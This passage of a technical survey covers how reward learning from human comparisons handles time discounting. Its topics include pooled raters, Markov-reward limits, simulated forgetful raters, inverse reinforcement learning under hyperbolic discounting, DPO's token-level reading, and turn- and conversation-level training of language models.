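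### Pooling patient and impatient raters

So far we have considered one person's preferences. In practice, engineers usually fit a single reward to answers from many raters, and this can break constant discounting even when every rater discounts at a constant rate. The table shows present values for two raters, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9 per step, and the average of those values.

| Reward | Rater with 0.5 | Rater with 0.9 | Average |
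|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 one step later | 6 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 at step 10 | 0.010 | 3.49 | 1.75 |
| 12 at step 11 | 0.006 | 3.77 | 1.89 |

Each rater is consistent, as the impatient one always prefers the 10 and the patient one always prefers the 12. On average, though, they prefer 10 now to 12 a step later, but 12 at step 11 to 10 at step 10. The impatient rater hardly cares about anything ten steps away, so the patient rater's preference almost entirely determines the later choice. As with the earlier choices between 100 and 110, no constant discount factor fits both results.

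RLHF pools raters' choices rather than their values, but the reversal can still occur. Under the logistic formula, the impatient rater picks 10 now 98% of the time and the patient one 31%, so about 65% of their pooled answers favour it. For the later pair, the figures are 50% and 43%, so only 47% of the pooled answers favour the 10. A researcher who treated these answers as one person's would conclude that the person's impatience declines with delay. Clips of a second or two would probably be too short to show the effect.

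Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the problem is general. Suppose the members of a group share one stream of outcomes and each discounts at a constant rate, but the rates differ. Any collective utility that respects unanimous preferences must then be time-inconsistent unless it follows one member's preferences. A weighted sum of the members' utilities is always biased towards the present if it gives weight to members who differ in patience. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on an outcome falls hyperbolically with delay, with k = 1, as in Sozou's result on uncertain risks. Majority voting does not avoid the problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

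People who choose on behalf of a group show the same pattern. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), participants made choices for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that pools objectives in this way. Each day it either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9. It adds the two discounted totals.

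| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids this difficulty in general. Suppose the objectives have weights w₁ and w₂ and discounts γ₁ and γ₂, and their combination has discount γ. Plans stay consistent from one step to the next only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, so if both weights are positive, all three discounts must be equal. Letting the discounts vary with state and action, as in the 2019 work, does not remove the conflict. If the discounts are equal and people differ only in what they value, a weighted sum of their Markov rewards is still a Markov reward.

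Multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step fixes this. After the first day, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and one more day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The state must include one extra number for each objective, its current weight.

Millner and Heal (2016), replying to Jackson and Yariv in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, arrive at the same shifting weights. They argue that a group can be time-consistent if its members' influence changes over time. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't restore a constant discount. Impatient members also lose nearly all their influence, and the preferences held at the start govern everything later. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights return gradually towards the original ones, which makes the group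 slightly less consistent. Either scheme would need an estimate of each rater's discount.

### How often people have such preferences

These theorems show that a Markov reward cannot express some preferences, many of them reasonable. The students who wanted their special dinners spread out show that some people have such preferences, but the theorems don't measure how many people have them about the things that raters judge. Skalse and Abate find that a Markov reward can express almost none of the goals in their three classes, but they count mathematically possible goals, whether or not anyone holds them. Abel and colleagues generated their tasks at random, so those tasks are not a sample of human wishes either.

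In response to the many experiments in which people depart from rational choice, Bowling and colleagues argue that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, so their theorem applies to anyone who can express their goals rationally. This is reasonable for a designer who can think a goal through. It helps less in RLHF, where the raters' choices are the only evidence of their goals, so the reward model is also fitted to whatever is irrational in those choices.

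The theorems also don't show how much harm a poor fit does. Skalse and Abate leave open whether there is a limit on the loss from using a Markov reward in place of a goal it cannot express. A variation on the opening example suggests that the loss can be zero or substantial, and that the person's choices may not reveal which. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 3 to a person, and every change from one to the other adds a bonus.

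| Bonus for a change | Value of BB | Value of BA | Does a Markov reward fit the ranking of two-step clips? | Best long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | Yes, with b > a | Always B |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes, with b > a | Alternate |
| 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 | No | Alternate |

With a bonus of 0.5, the person's preferences depend on history, but the fitted reward still leads to the right behaviour. With a bonus of 2.5, the choices contradict each other, and a careful engineer could notice. In the middle case, a Markov reward reproduces the ranking of every two-step clip, but a system trained on it chooses B forever, for an average of 3 per step, when alternating would give the person 3.5. A two-step clip can contain only one change, so it understates the value of changing repeatedly. Three-step clips would expose the conflict, because this person values BAB at 10 and BBB at 9, which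 requires a > b, but also prefers ABA to AAA, which requires b > a.

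## Simulated raters who discount or forget

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it misrepresents how raters weight time. They therefore simulate raters, choosing both the reward and the weighting of time. The measurements are exact, but they apply to people only as far as people resemble the simulated raters.

### A rater who forgets the start of a clip

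Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for learning from comparisons in which a program plays the rater. In one version, the program scores each clip by

score = last reward + 0.9 × (the one before) + 0.81 × (the one before that) + …

and always prefers the clip with the higher score. Lee and colleagues call this rater myopic, reasoning that a person may remember the end of a clip best. "Forgetful" is a better name, because ordinary discounting gives the most weight to the start of a clip and this rater gives it to the end. The learning algorithm does not know about the weights and fits the usual undiscounted sum.

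A factor of 0.9 per step discounts early steps heavily in 50-step clips, the length used in the walking tasks. The last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first 25 carry less than 7%. In the robot-arm tasks, where clips have 25 steps, the last ten carry 70%.

Such uneven weights can reverse a ranking. In the table, a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step at full speed, 0.5 at half speed and 0 on the ground.

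| Clip | Plain sum | Forgetful rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed for 40 steps, then on the ground for 10 | 40 | 3.4 |
| Half speed for all 50 steps | 25 | 5.0 |
| On the ground for 40 steps, then full speed for 10 | 10 | 6.5 |

The forgetful rater ranks the three clips in the reverse order of the plain sum. But if the reward is steady within each clip, the weights don't change the ranking. A robot that earns 1 at every step beats one that earns 0.8 by 50 to 40 in the plain sum, and by 9.9 to 8.0 in the forgetful rater's score.

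Most real clips fall between these cases. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed. If each step's reward is independent, the forgetful rater prefers the clip with the lower plain sum in about 29% of pairs of 50-step clips. If half the variance comes from lasting differences between clips, such as one robot being faster throughout, this happens in about 6% of pairs, mostly ones whose sums are close.

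### Forgetting compared with random mistakes

The benchmark's other simulated raters include a perfect one, which always prefers the larger plain sum, one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a noisy one, which makes more errors when the two sums are closer. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods often performed poorly with raters who make random errors. Softening the labels to allow for these errors, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, hardly helped.

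*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested these raters on five tasks. The table shows the results for PEBBLE, which builds on the 2017 method by exploring before collecting any comparisons and recalculating old rewards whenever the reward model changes. Each figure is an average over four to six different numbers of comparisons, from 50 to 2,000 for the walking and running tasks and from 2,500 to 20,000 for the robot arm. A score of 1 means that the system earned as much true reward during training as one trained on the true reward.

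| Task | Perfect | Forgetful | Wrong 10% of the time | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Running cheetah | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Arm pressing a button | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Arm sweeping a ball into a hole | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| All 24 conditions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

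Overall, the forgetful rater did not lower the score, while giving wrong answers 10% of the time lowered it by almost a fifth. Individual results are less reliable because each comes from ten runs that often differed widely. For the four-legged walker, replacing the perfect rater with the forgetful one lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.73 with 1,000 comparisons, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 with 2,000. The forgetful rater's lead in three of the tasks is probably due to chance.

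In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of rater with five runs per task, and their results are also mixed. With PEBBLE, the two-legged walker's return fell from 877 under the perfect rater to 763 under the forgetful one, while the four-legged walker's return hardly changed (620 and 623). The arm's success rate also hardly changed for pressing a button (100% and 99.8%), but it rose from 37% to 48% for hammering.

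One likely reason for the small effect is that the forgetful rater's errors are relatively harmless. A rater who answers wrongly 10% of the time does so even when one robot walks well and the other lies on the ground, and these errors distort the fit badly. The forgetful rater gets those pairs right, and much of the remaining distortion probably averages out across clips, as it would have in 2017.

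The tasks also limited the harm from forgetting, because they give some reward at nearly every step. Forgetting should do more harm in tasks with rare rewards, which Lee and colleagues left to later work. Suppose a forgetful rater compares whole deliveries of 50 steps, and the robot gets a penalty of 100 for hitting a vase at step 5. That step has a weight of only 0.009, so the rater counts the broken vase as a loss of 0.87, and a bonus of 1 at the last step outweighs it. The vase never appears late in a delivery, so no other comparison corrects the error. A robot trained on a reward that matched these choices would hit the vase whenever doing so earned it the bonus.

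A better reward model may reduce the harm in ordinary tasks. Metcalf and colleagues' method also trains the reward model to predict the robot's next state, using everything the robot has done as well as the clips that raters compared. For the four-legged walker with 1,000 comparisons, the method scored 1.1 with both the perfect and the forgetful rater.

Real raters can disagree with a hand-written reward far more often than these simulated raters do. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated robot's attempts at backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward written by experts. Flaws in the written reward may explain some of the disagreement, and nobody knows how much the students' weighting of time contributed. The robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these answers, using a method that filters out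 answers it classifies as unreliable and reverses the most doubtful ones.

### Learning from what people do

The other main evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions instead of their comparisons. This difference matters for discounting because a person who acts has to plan ahead and may abandon the plan, whereas a rater judges a clip that is already over.

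Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ for the three steps. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, the weights start again from 1, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the person goes home instead.

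An observer who assumes a constant discount can't explain this as a sensible plan, because going home without buying the membership would have saved 1. The observer must conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships or made a mistake. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method for inferring preferences that allows for hyperbolic discounting. With this method, an observer can recognise someone who wants the benefit of exercise but doesn't follow through.

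### Short-sighted drivers

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biases can make people's preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the bias is. They simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function. The biases included a low discount factor, planning only a few steps ahead, hyperbolic discounting, and judging an episode by its best moment. With enough data, every bias helped the observer at some strength, except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

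Their driving example shows why. A car approaches slower traffic, and the observer considers four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. The table gives the probability that the observer typically assigned to the true reward function after watching, converted from the researchers' average log losses.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability of the true reward |
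|---|---|
| 7 | 25% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 3 | 50% |

Guessing would also give 25%, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged between two other cars whatever the reward. The short-sighted drivers drove worse but revealed more about what they wanted, because they left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise.

The benefit disappears if the observer gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that everyone was rational apart from random errors, and the results were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the person's behaviour. In one grid, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

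A roughly correct model was often good enough. Inference was often much better when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength than when it assumed rationality. It was also better when the observer assumed a low discount factor for someone who actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. If the same holds for comparisons, it could be worth including an approximate weighting of time even when its exact shape is unknown.

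Learning the bias from data would remove the need to guess it. Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to their neural network being more fragile than exact planning, and also concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

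### How small errors in the model affect the reward

No model of people is exact, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can lead to either a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of human behaviour, they can construct a person who behaves as closely to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the fitted reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver would have to be unusually likely to steer by 12.31 degrees, but not by 12.30 or 12.32. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

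Their positive result limits the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the person's true choice probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant c measures how sharply the observed choices distinguish one reward from another. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2.

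The bound requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but a simple navigation task violates it. In their tests with simulated biases and human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the human did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

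This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' poor results, because a person who plans four steps ahead can behave very differently from a rational one, and the bound then allows a large error.

Much of this should carry over to comparisons, since a rater choosing between two clips is choosing between two actions. The negative result does not apply, because it holds only for continuous actions. The logistic choice formula is log-concave when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the delivery van. But one comparison can reveal only one combination of those features, so the theorem's other condition could hold only on average over many different pairs. The theorem would need to be adapted to allow this. Neither condition is guaranteed when a neural network computes the reward.

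The divergence can still indicate how serious an error about time is. It is about 0.0003 for the exponential rater with a half-weight delay of one minute, who chose the early reward in a 1.5-second clip 51.3% of the time instead of 50%. It is 0.14, about 400 times as large, for the viewer with a discount of 0.8 per step, who chose A 48% of the time when the undiscounted sum predicted 73%.

### When the right model is not enough

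The errors so far have come from assuming the wrong discounting, but Skalse and Abate prove that even knowing the person's discount curve may not solve the problem. If the person's discounting isn't exponential, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward to identify the right policy, even with unlimited observations. This limit applies to every algorithm because the behaviour itself doesn't contain the necessary information.

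A variation on the gym example shows how this can happen. The table compares two people with the same hyperbolic weights but different rewards. Going home is worth 0 to both, and neither foresees changing their mind.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
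| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan, seen from the start | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

At each decision, the options have the same values for both people, so the two people behave identically, even if they make random errors that depend on those values. An assistant should encourage Person 1 to exercise and leave Person 2 alone, but it could not tell them apart however long it watched them.

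A single type of comparison would distinguish Person 1 from Person 2. Suppose each compares a clip of someone who buys a membership, exercises and gets the benefit with a clip of someone who buys one and goes home. If they weight the steps of a clip as they would weight their own future, the exercise clip is worth 1 to Person 1 and the other clip is worth −1, so under the logistic formula Person 1 chooses the exercise clip 88% of the time. To Person 2 the exercise clip is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 1, so Person 2 chooses the exercise clip only 38% of the time.

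Comparisons can succeed here because raters see behaviour they would not carry out themselves, and because they cannot abandon a plan halfway through a clip. The impossibility result for actions therefore does not apply directly to comparisons of multi-step segments. Comparisons may not always suffice, though, because we knew the discount curve in this example, and one-step comparisons cannot reveal even a constant discount factor under the summed-reward model.

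### Estimating a rater's weights

Economists routinely estimate discounting from choices between payments of known size, but in RLHF both the rewards and the weights are unknown. Schultheis and colleagues estimated their discount curves from simulated decisions, not comparisons. Preference Transformer's importance weights do come from human comparisons, but a high weight near the end of a segment may mean either that the rater remembers endings best or that important events tended to happen there.

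Engineers could separate the two by showing the same good event at different points in otherwise uneventful clips and asking a rater to compare each clip with one in which nothing happens. If p is the probability that the rater chooses the clip with the event, then under the logistic formula the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the event's reward times its weight. Dividing the log-odds for an early event by those for a late one cancels the unknown reward and leaves the ratio of the weights.

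For example, suppose a rater picks the clip with the event 95% of the time when it comes at the last step, and 74% of the time when it comes ten steps earlier. The log-odds are about 3 and 1.05, so the earlier event has 35% of the later one's weight, or a factor of 0.9 per step counting back from the end. With 200 comparisons of each kind, the standard error of the factor would be about 0.02, so a few hundred comparisons would be enough to detect weighting as steep as the forgetful rater's.

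Finding the shape of the curve would be harder. If the event comes five steps before the end, exponential weights that match the other two points predict that the rater picks it 85% of the time, and hyperbolic weights predict 83%. Even if the other two points were known exactly, telling these apart would take several hundred comparisons at the halfway point. Mild discounting would also take many more answers to detect.

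The method depends on raters making errors in the way the logistic formula assumes. A rater who never errs would always pick the clip with the event, no matter when it occurred. The engineers would then have to have the rater compare a clip that has a small event late with one that has a larger event early, and find the sizes at which the rater's choice switches. They would need an independent measure of size, such as the number of coins collected.

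The event should also leave the situation unchanged once it is over. Otherwise, a rater may prefer one position to another because of what is likely to happen after the clip, and the estimated weighting of time would wrongly include this preference.

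## Language-model answers, conversations and AI raters

People who rate language models usually read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices with the same logistic formula as before, but the reward applies to a different unit. If a whole answer counts as one action, it earns a single reward, so there is nothing to sum or discount. The assumption that rewards add up over steps returns when researchers divide an answer into tokens (the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time) or a conversation into turns.

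### One score for a whole answer

The companies behind the leading models disclose little about their current training recipes, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the typical one. The reward model is a language model that takes the prompt and the full answer as input and produces a number at the last token. This number replaces the summed rewards in the formula.

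In Markov decision process terms, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode ends after one step. Researchers call this a contextual bandit.

Since the score can be any function of the text, order and history inside an answer pose no formal problem. No Markov reward for single steps could fit the person who liked variety and preferred AB to AA and BA to BB, but here each whole answer is one action, so all four can have their own scores. The score can also fit a rater who judges an answer by its worst sentence, or by its peak and its end. The formula still can't fit a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

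A reward model may fail to learn a rule that it could in principle represent. Its score also reflects the raters' reading habits, so if they skim the second half of long answers, a mistake there will lower the score only slightly.

As with any one-step segment, the comparisons provide no information about a discount factor, but the training that follows has many steps. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes that the reward model treats the whole answer as one action, while reinforcement learning usually proceeds token by token. The whole score arrives at the last token, and earlier tokens carry only a small penalty for drifting from the original model. RLHF for language models typically has no discount, so dividing the answer into tokens doesn't change the total. With a discount of 0.999 per token, a score at the end of a 1,000-token answer would keep only 37% of its weight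 at the first token. The system could then gain by making good answers shorter and bad answers longer, whatever the raters thought about length.

### Two readings of the same training

A chatbot's reply rarely ends the conversation, so the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the user's response leads to a new state. In their 2023 work on mistaking advantage for reward, Knox and colleagues ask what the usual training assumes in this setting for systems such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

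Under the summed-reward interpretation, the fitted score is the reward for one reply. Training then maximises each reply's score and ignores later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has justified this choice and that rewards in a sequential task are supposed to accumulate.

Under the regret interpretation, the fitted score is the optimal advantage. This already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so ignoring later turns does no harm. The algorithm is the same under either interpretation.

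Suppose a user asks for a restaurant booking without naming a part of town. The system can guess, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, or it can ask, which earns 0 now and leads to a booking with a reward of 3. A rater who counts only the reply's immediate reward prefers the guess 73% of the time. A rater who judges by regret assigns 2 to the guess and 0 to the question, and so prefers the question 88% of the time. The usual training would produce a system that guesses if it used the first rater's preferences, and one that asks if it used the second's.

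The regret interpretation better explains why training on single replies produces chatbots that can hold a conversation, but this doesn't show that raters judge replies by regret. The supporting evidence comes mostly from people watching a van on a small grid, where they could see the destination, whereas a rater who reads one reply has to imagine what the user will say next.

The regret and summed-reward readings agree if the answer ends the interaction. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same state, and no further reward is possible after the last token, so the difference in regret equals the difference in summed reward. The dispute therefore matters only when the conversation continues after the answer.

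### A reward for every token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with a separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself until its probabilities predict the raters' choices. Its inventors derived it for whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also has a token-level reading, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

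score = β Σ log [ π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π_ref. Each term acts as a reward for one token. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of about 0.07, and one whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.03 gets about −0.23. The program adds up each answer's rewards without a discount and puts the difference between the two sums into the logistic formula. This has the same form as the summed-reward model of 2017, with tokens in place of video frames.

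It restricts the raters much less than the 2017 version did, because the state is all the text so far. Every history is its own state, which is the general repair that makes any consistent set of verdicts Markov. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can reproduce the choices implied by any reward for tokens, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. The proof uses the relation

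token score = r + V(next state) − V(present state)

where r is the true reward for the token and V is the value of the best continuation, including the penalty for drifting. The intermediate values cancel, as they do for regret. The value at the end is 0 and the value at the start is the same for both answers, so the difference in scores equals the difference in true rewards. If raters compared fragments that stopped halfway, the value at the end would not cancel.

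Each token score is therefore an optimal advantage, as in the regret model. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same equivalence.

The predicted choices depend only on each answer's total score, so an answer with one wrong word could lose 2 points at that word or at the final full stop without changing the predictions. To see how a trained model divides the score among words, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model gave low scores to the altered words and left the other scores much as they were. This is encouraging, but it comes from only a handful of examples.

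They also searched for answers with a high total instead of generating one token after another. Keeping the five best partial answers at each stage raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points when GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries that raters had preferred. With more than five, the answers grew much longer and won less often. The search was probably exploiting errors in the scores, as the robot-arm planner did when it searched too hard for a way to open the drawer.

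### Scores for half an answer

A standard reward model gives no usable score before the last token. Nikulkov tested this by showing reward models only the first half of each of two answers and having them predict which answer the rater had chosen. The models came from the Qwen3 family, and the data were 80,000 public comparisons, with a tenth held out. The largest model was right 93.5% of the time with whole answers and 60.1% with halves. The smaller models, up to 8 billion parameters, performed at about chance on halves.

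To remedy this, Nikulkov trains the score at each token to forecast the final score. The training adds two penalties to the usual loss: the squared gap between each score and the final one, and the squared gap between neighbouring scores. Each token's reward is then the change in the forecast. If the forecasts after each of four tokens are 0.2, 0.5, −1.0 and −0.6, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, −1.5 and 0.4, which add up to the final score of −0.6.

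Like the changes in the worst moment's score, these differences add up to the score that predicts the rater's choice, even if the rater doesn't judge by adding. The sum must also be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, the same four rewards would total −0.45, which doesn't match that score.

With the new training, accuracy on halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for the largest model and from 48.0% to 63.5% for the smallest. The largest model's accuracy on whole answers stayed at 93.6%. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 where an 8 belonged. The forecast fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers turned out right.

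The first half usually predicts the choice, which suggests that quality is fairly steady within these answers. If so, raters who gave more weight to the opening or the ending would mostly make the same choices, just as the simulated forgetful rater did little harm when robots walked at a steady speed. Answers whose quality changes late, such as a proof that fails in its last line, would be a harder test.

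A forecast also differs from a judgment of the text so far because, as Nikulkov acknowledges, it depends on which model will finish the answer. A promising opening therefore deserves a lower score if a weaker model will continue it. The forecasts were also imperfect, and their errors still followed a pattern that exact expected values would not show.

Nikulkov also compared this approach with a method using DPO-style token scores. On the largest model, the DPO-style scores reached 78.3% on halves and only 82.6% on whole answers. Both methods can in principle represent any verdict on a complete answer, so the 11-point gap between them on whole answers is better evidence of how well each method learns than of whether people judge an answer by adding up the values of its parts.

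Judgements of whole solutions are a poor guide to where an error is. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 out of 100 after training only on whether final answers were correct. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but it was also nine times as large.

### Discounting turn by turn

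Agents that use tools act over several turns, for example by writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several runs for each problem and compares each run's reward with the group's average. It treats a run as one action, so every token in it gets the same credit.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) treats each turn as an action instead. A correct final answer adds a reward of 1 at the last turn, and a formatting error subtracts 0.1 at the turn where it occurs. Each turn's credit is the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. In a correct run of three turns with γ = 0.9, the turns receive credits of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With a formatting error in the second turn, the credits become 0.72, 0.8 and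 1. Wrong runs also receive up to 0.5 if their code resembles that of correct runs.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.26% on five mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 49.78% after GRPO. Ding and colleagues also varied the discount and measured the average score on two of the benchmarks.

| Discount per turn | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.39 |
| 0.7 | 45.14 |
| 0.9 | 46.86 |
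| 1.0 | 46.18 |

They conclude that a discount factor of 0.9 is best and that the choice matters, but the evidence is weak. The row for 1.0 is identical to a result they report elsewhere for training without partial credit for wrong runs, so the comparison between 0.9 and 1.0 probably changes both the discount and the partial credit. When they added the discount without the partial credit, the average fell from 46.18 to 45.29.

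No run had more than three turns, and an automatic check supplied the main reward, so none of this is evidence about human judgement. The discount is purely a training choice, but it still builds in a preference for speed. The opening turn gets a credit of 1 if the agent answers correctly in one turn and 0.81 if it takes three, so the agent learns to favour quick answers even when a user would happily wait for a more careful one.

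### Comparing whole conversations

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of how language models handle extended interaction, contrasts RLHF on single replies with newer methods that train on whole conversations. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, explain why judging single turns can mislead. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but it should ask for details when it has too little information, and a rater can't tell which reply was better without seeing how the user responds. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until the negotiation ends.

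The raters compare two complete conversations with the same starting point, and their choice may depend on the transcripts in any way. The main algorithm looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, rather than fitting a reward. This allows for circular preferences. Suppose a rater prefers brisk teachers to patient ones, patient to playful, and playful to brisk, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can represent these preferences, but a teacher who uses each style a third of the time would be preferred half the time against a teacher who uses any one of them.

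Shani and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons in which one language model taught another. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the transcripts, using criteria such as clarity and encouraging questions. The researchers also trained a version of RLHF that fits a single reward to each complete conversation. This version won 54.8% of comparisons against ordinary single-turn RLHF when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and 82% when it had 3 billion. The method without a reward won 71% and 86% of comparisons against the conversation-level version at the same two sizes.

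In one of the single-turn baselines, the judge compared two possible replies by reading how each conversation ended. Another model, used as a cheaper judge, still preferred conversation-level RLHF over this baseline 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's consequences go out of date as the teacher changes during training. Single-turn comparisons also cover only replies that follow the same conversation, so they never compare overall approaches.

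The experiment favours asking about the whole conversation, at least with these judges. It doesn't test whether adding the scores for individual turns would predict the verdict on the whole conversation, because no version of the method did this.

### Ratings of turns and ratings of sessions

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's verdicts on long conversations or agent runs equal the sum of their verdicts on the turns, though some recent work assumes they do. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a set of rules to score each turn, then averages those scores to get a session score. The session score is therefore additive by definition, apart from dividing by the number of turns, and doesn't use any user's overall verdict.

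*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) collects satisfaction ratings of individual turns from the users who had the conversations. It argues that session-level outcomes can dilute the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied. This may well be right, but a session's value could still be the sum of its turns' values. If one turn is worth −10 and the others are worth about 1 each, that one turn can decide the total. Adding fails only if a turn's value depends on what surrounds it.

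The choice of rule matters more here than for video clips of equal length, because sessions vary so much in length. The table shows three sessions whose turns a user has rated from 1 to 5.

| Session | Turn ratings | Sum | Average | Worst turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5, 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

From best to worst, the order is A, B, C by the sum; C, A, B by the average; C, B, A by the worst turn; and B, C, A by the last turn. No two rules give the same order. The sum also rewards length, which is odd when a user wanted a quick fix and got it in two turns. The peak-end rule would predict a verdict close to the last two columns, but the evidence for it comes mostly from studies of pain, and a user can reread a conversation instead of relying on memory.

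In a good test, users would rate every turn and then the whole session, and researchers would compare how well each rule predicts session ratings they had held back. Other users should rate only the session, in case rating each turn changes how people judge the whole. The step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may matter more to a user than the step from 4 to 5, so the researchers would have to estimate how much each step matters before concluding that people don't judge a session by adding up its turns.

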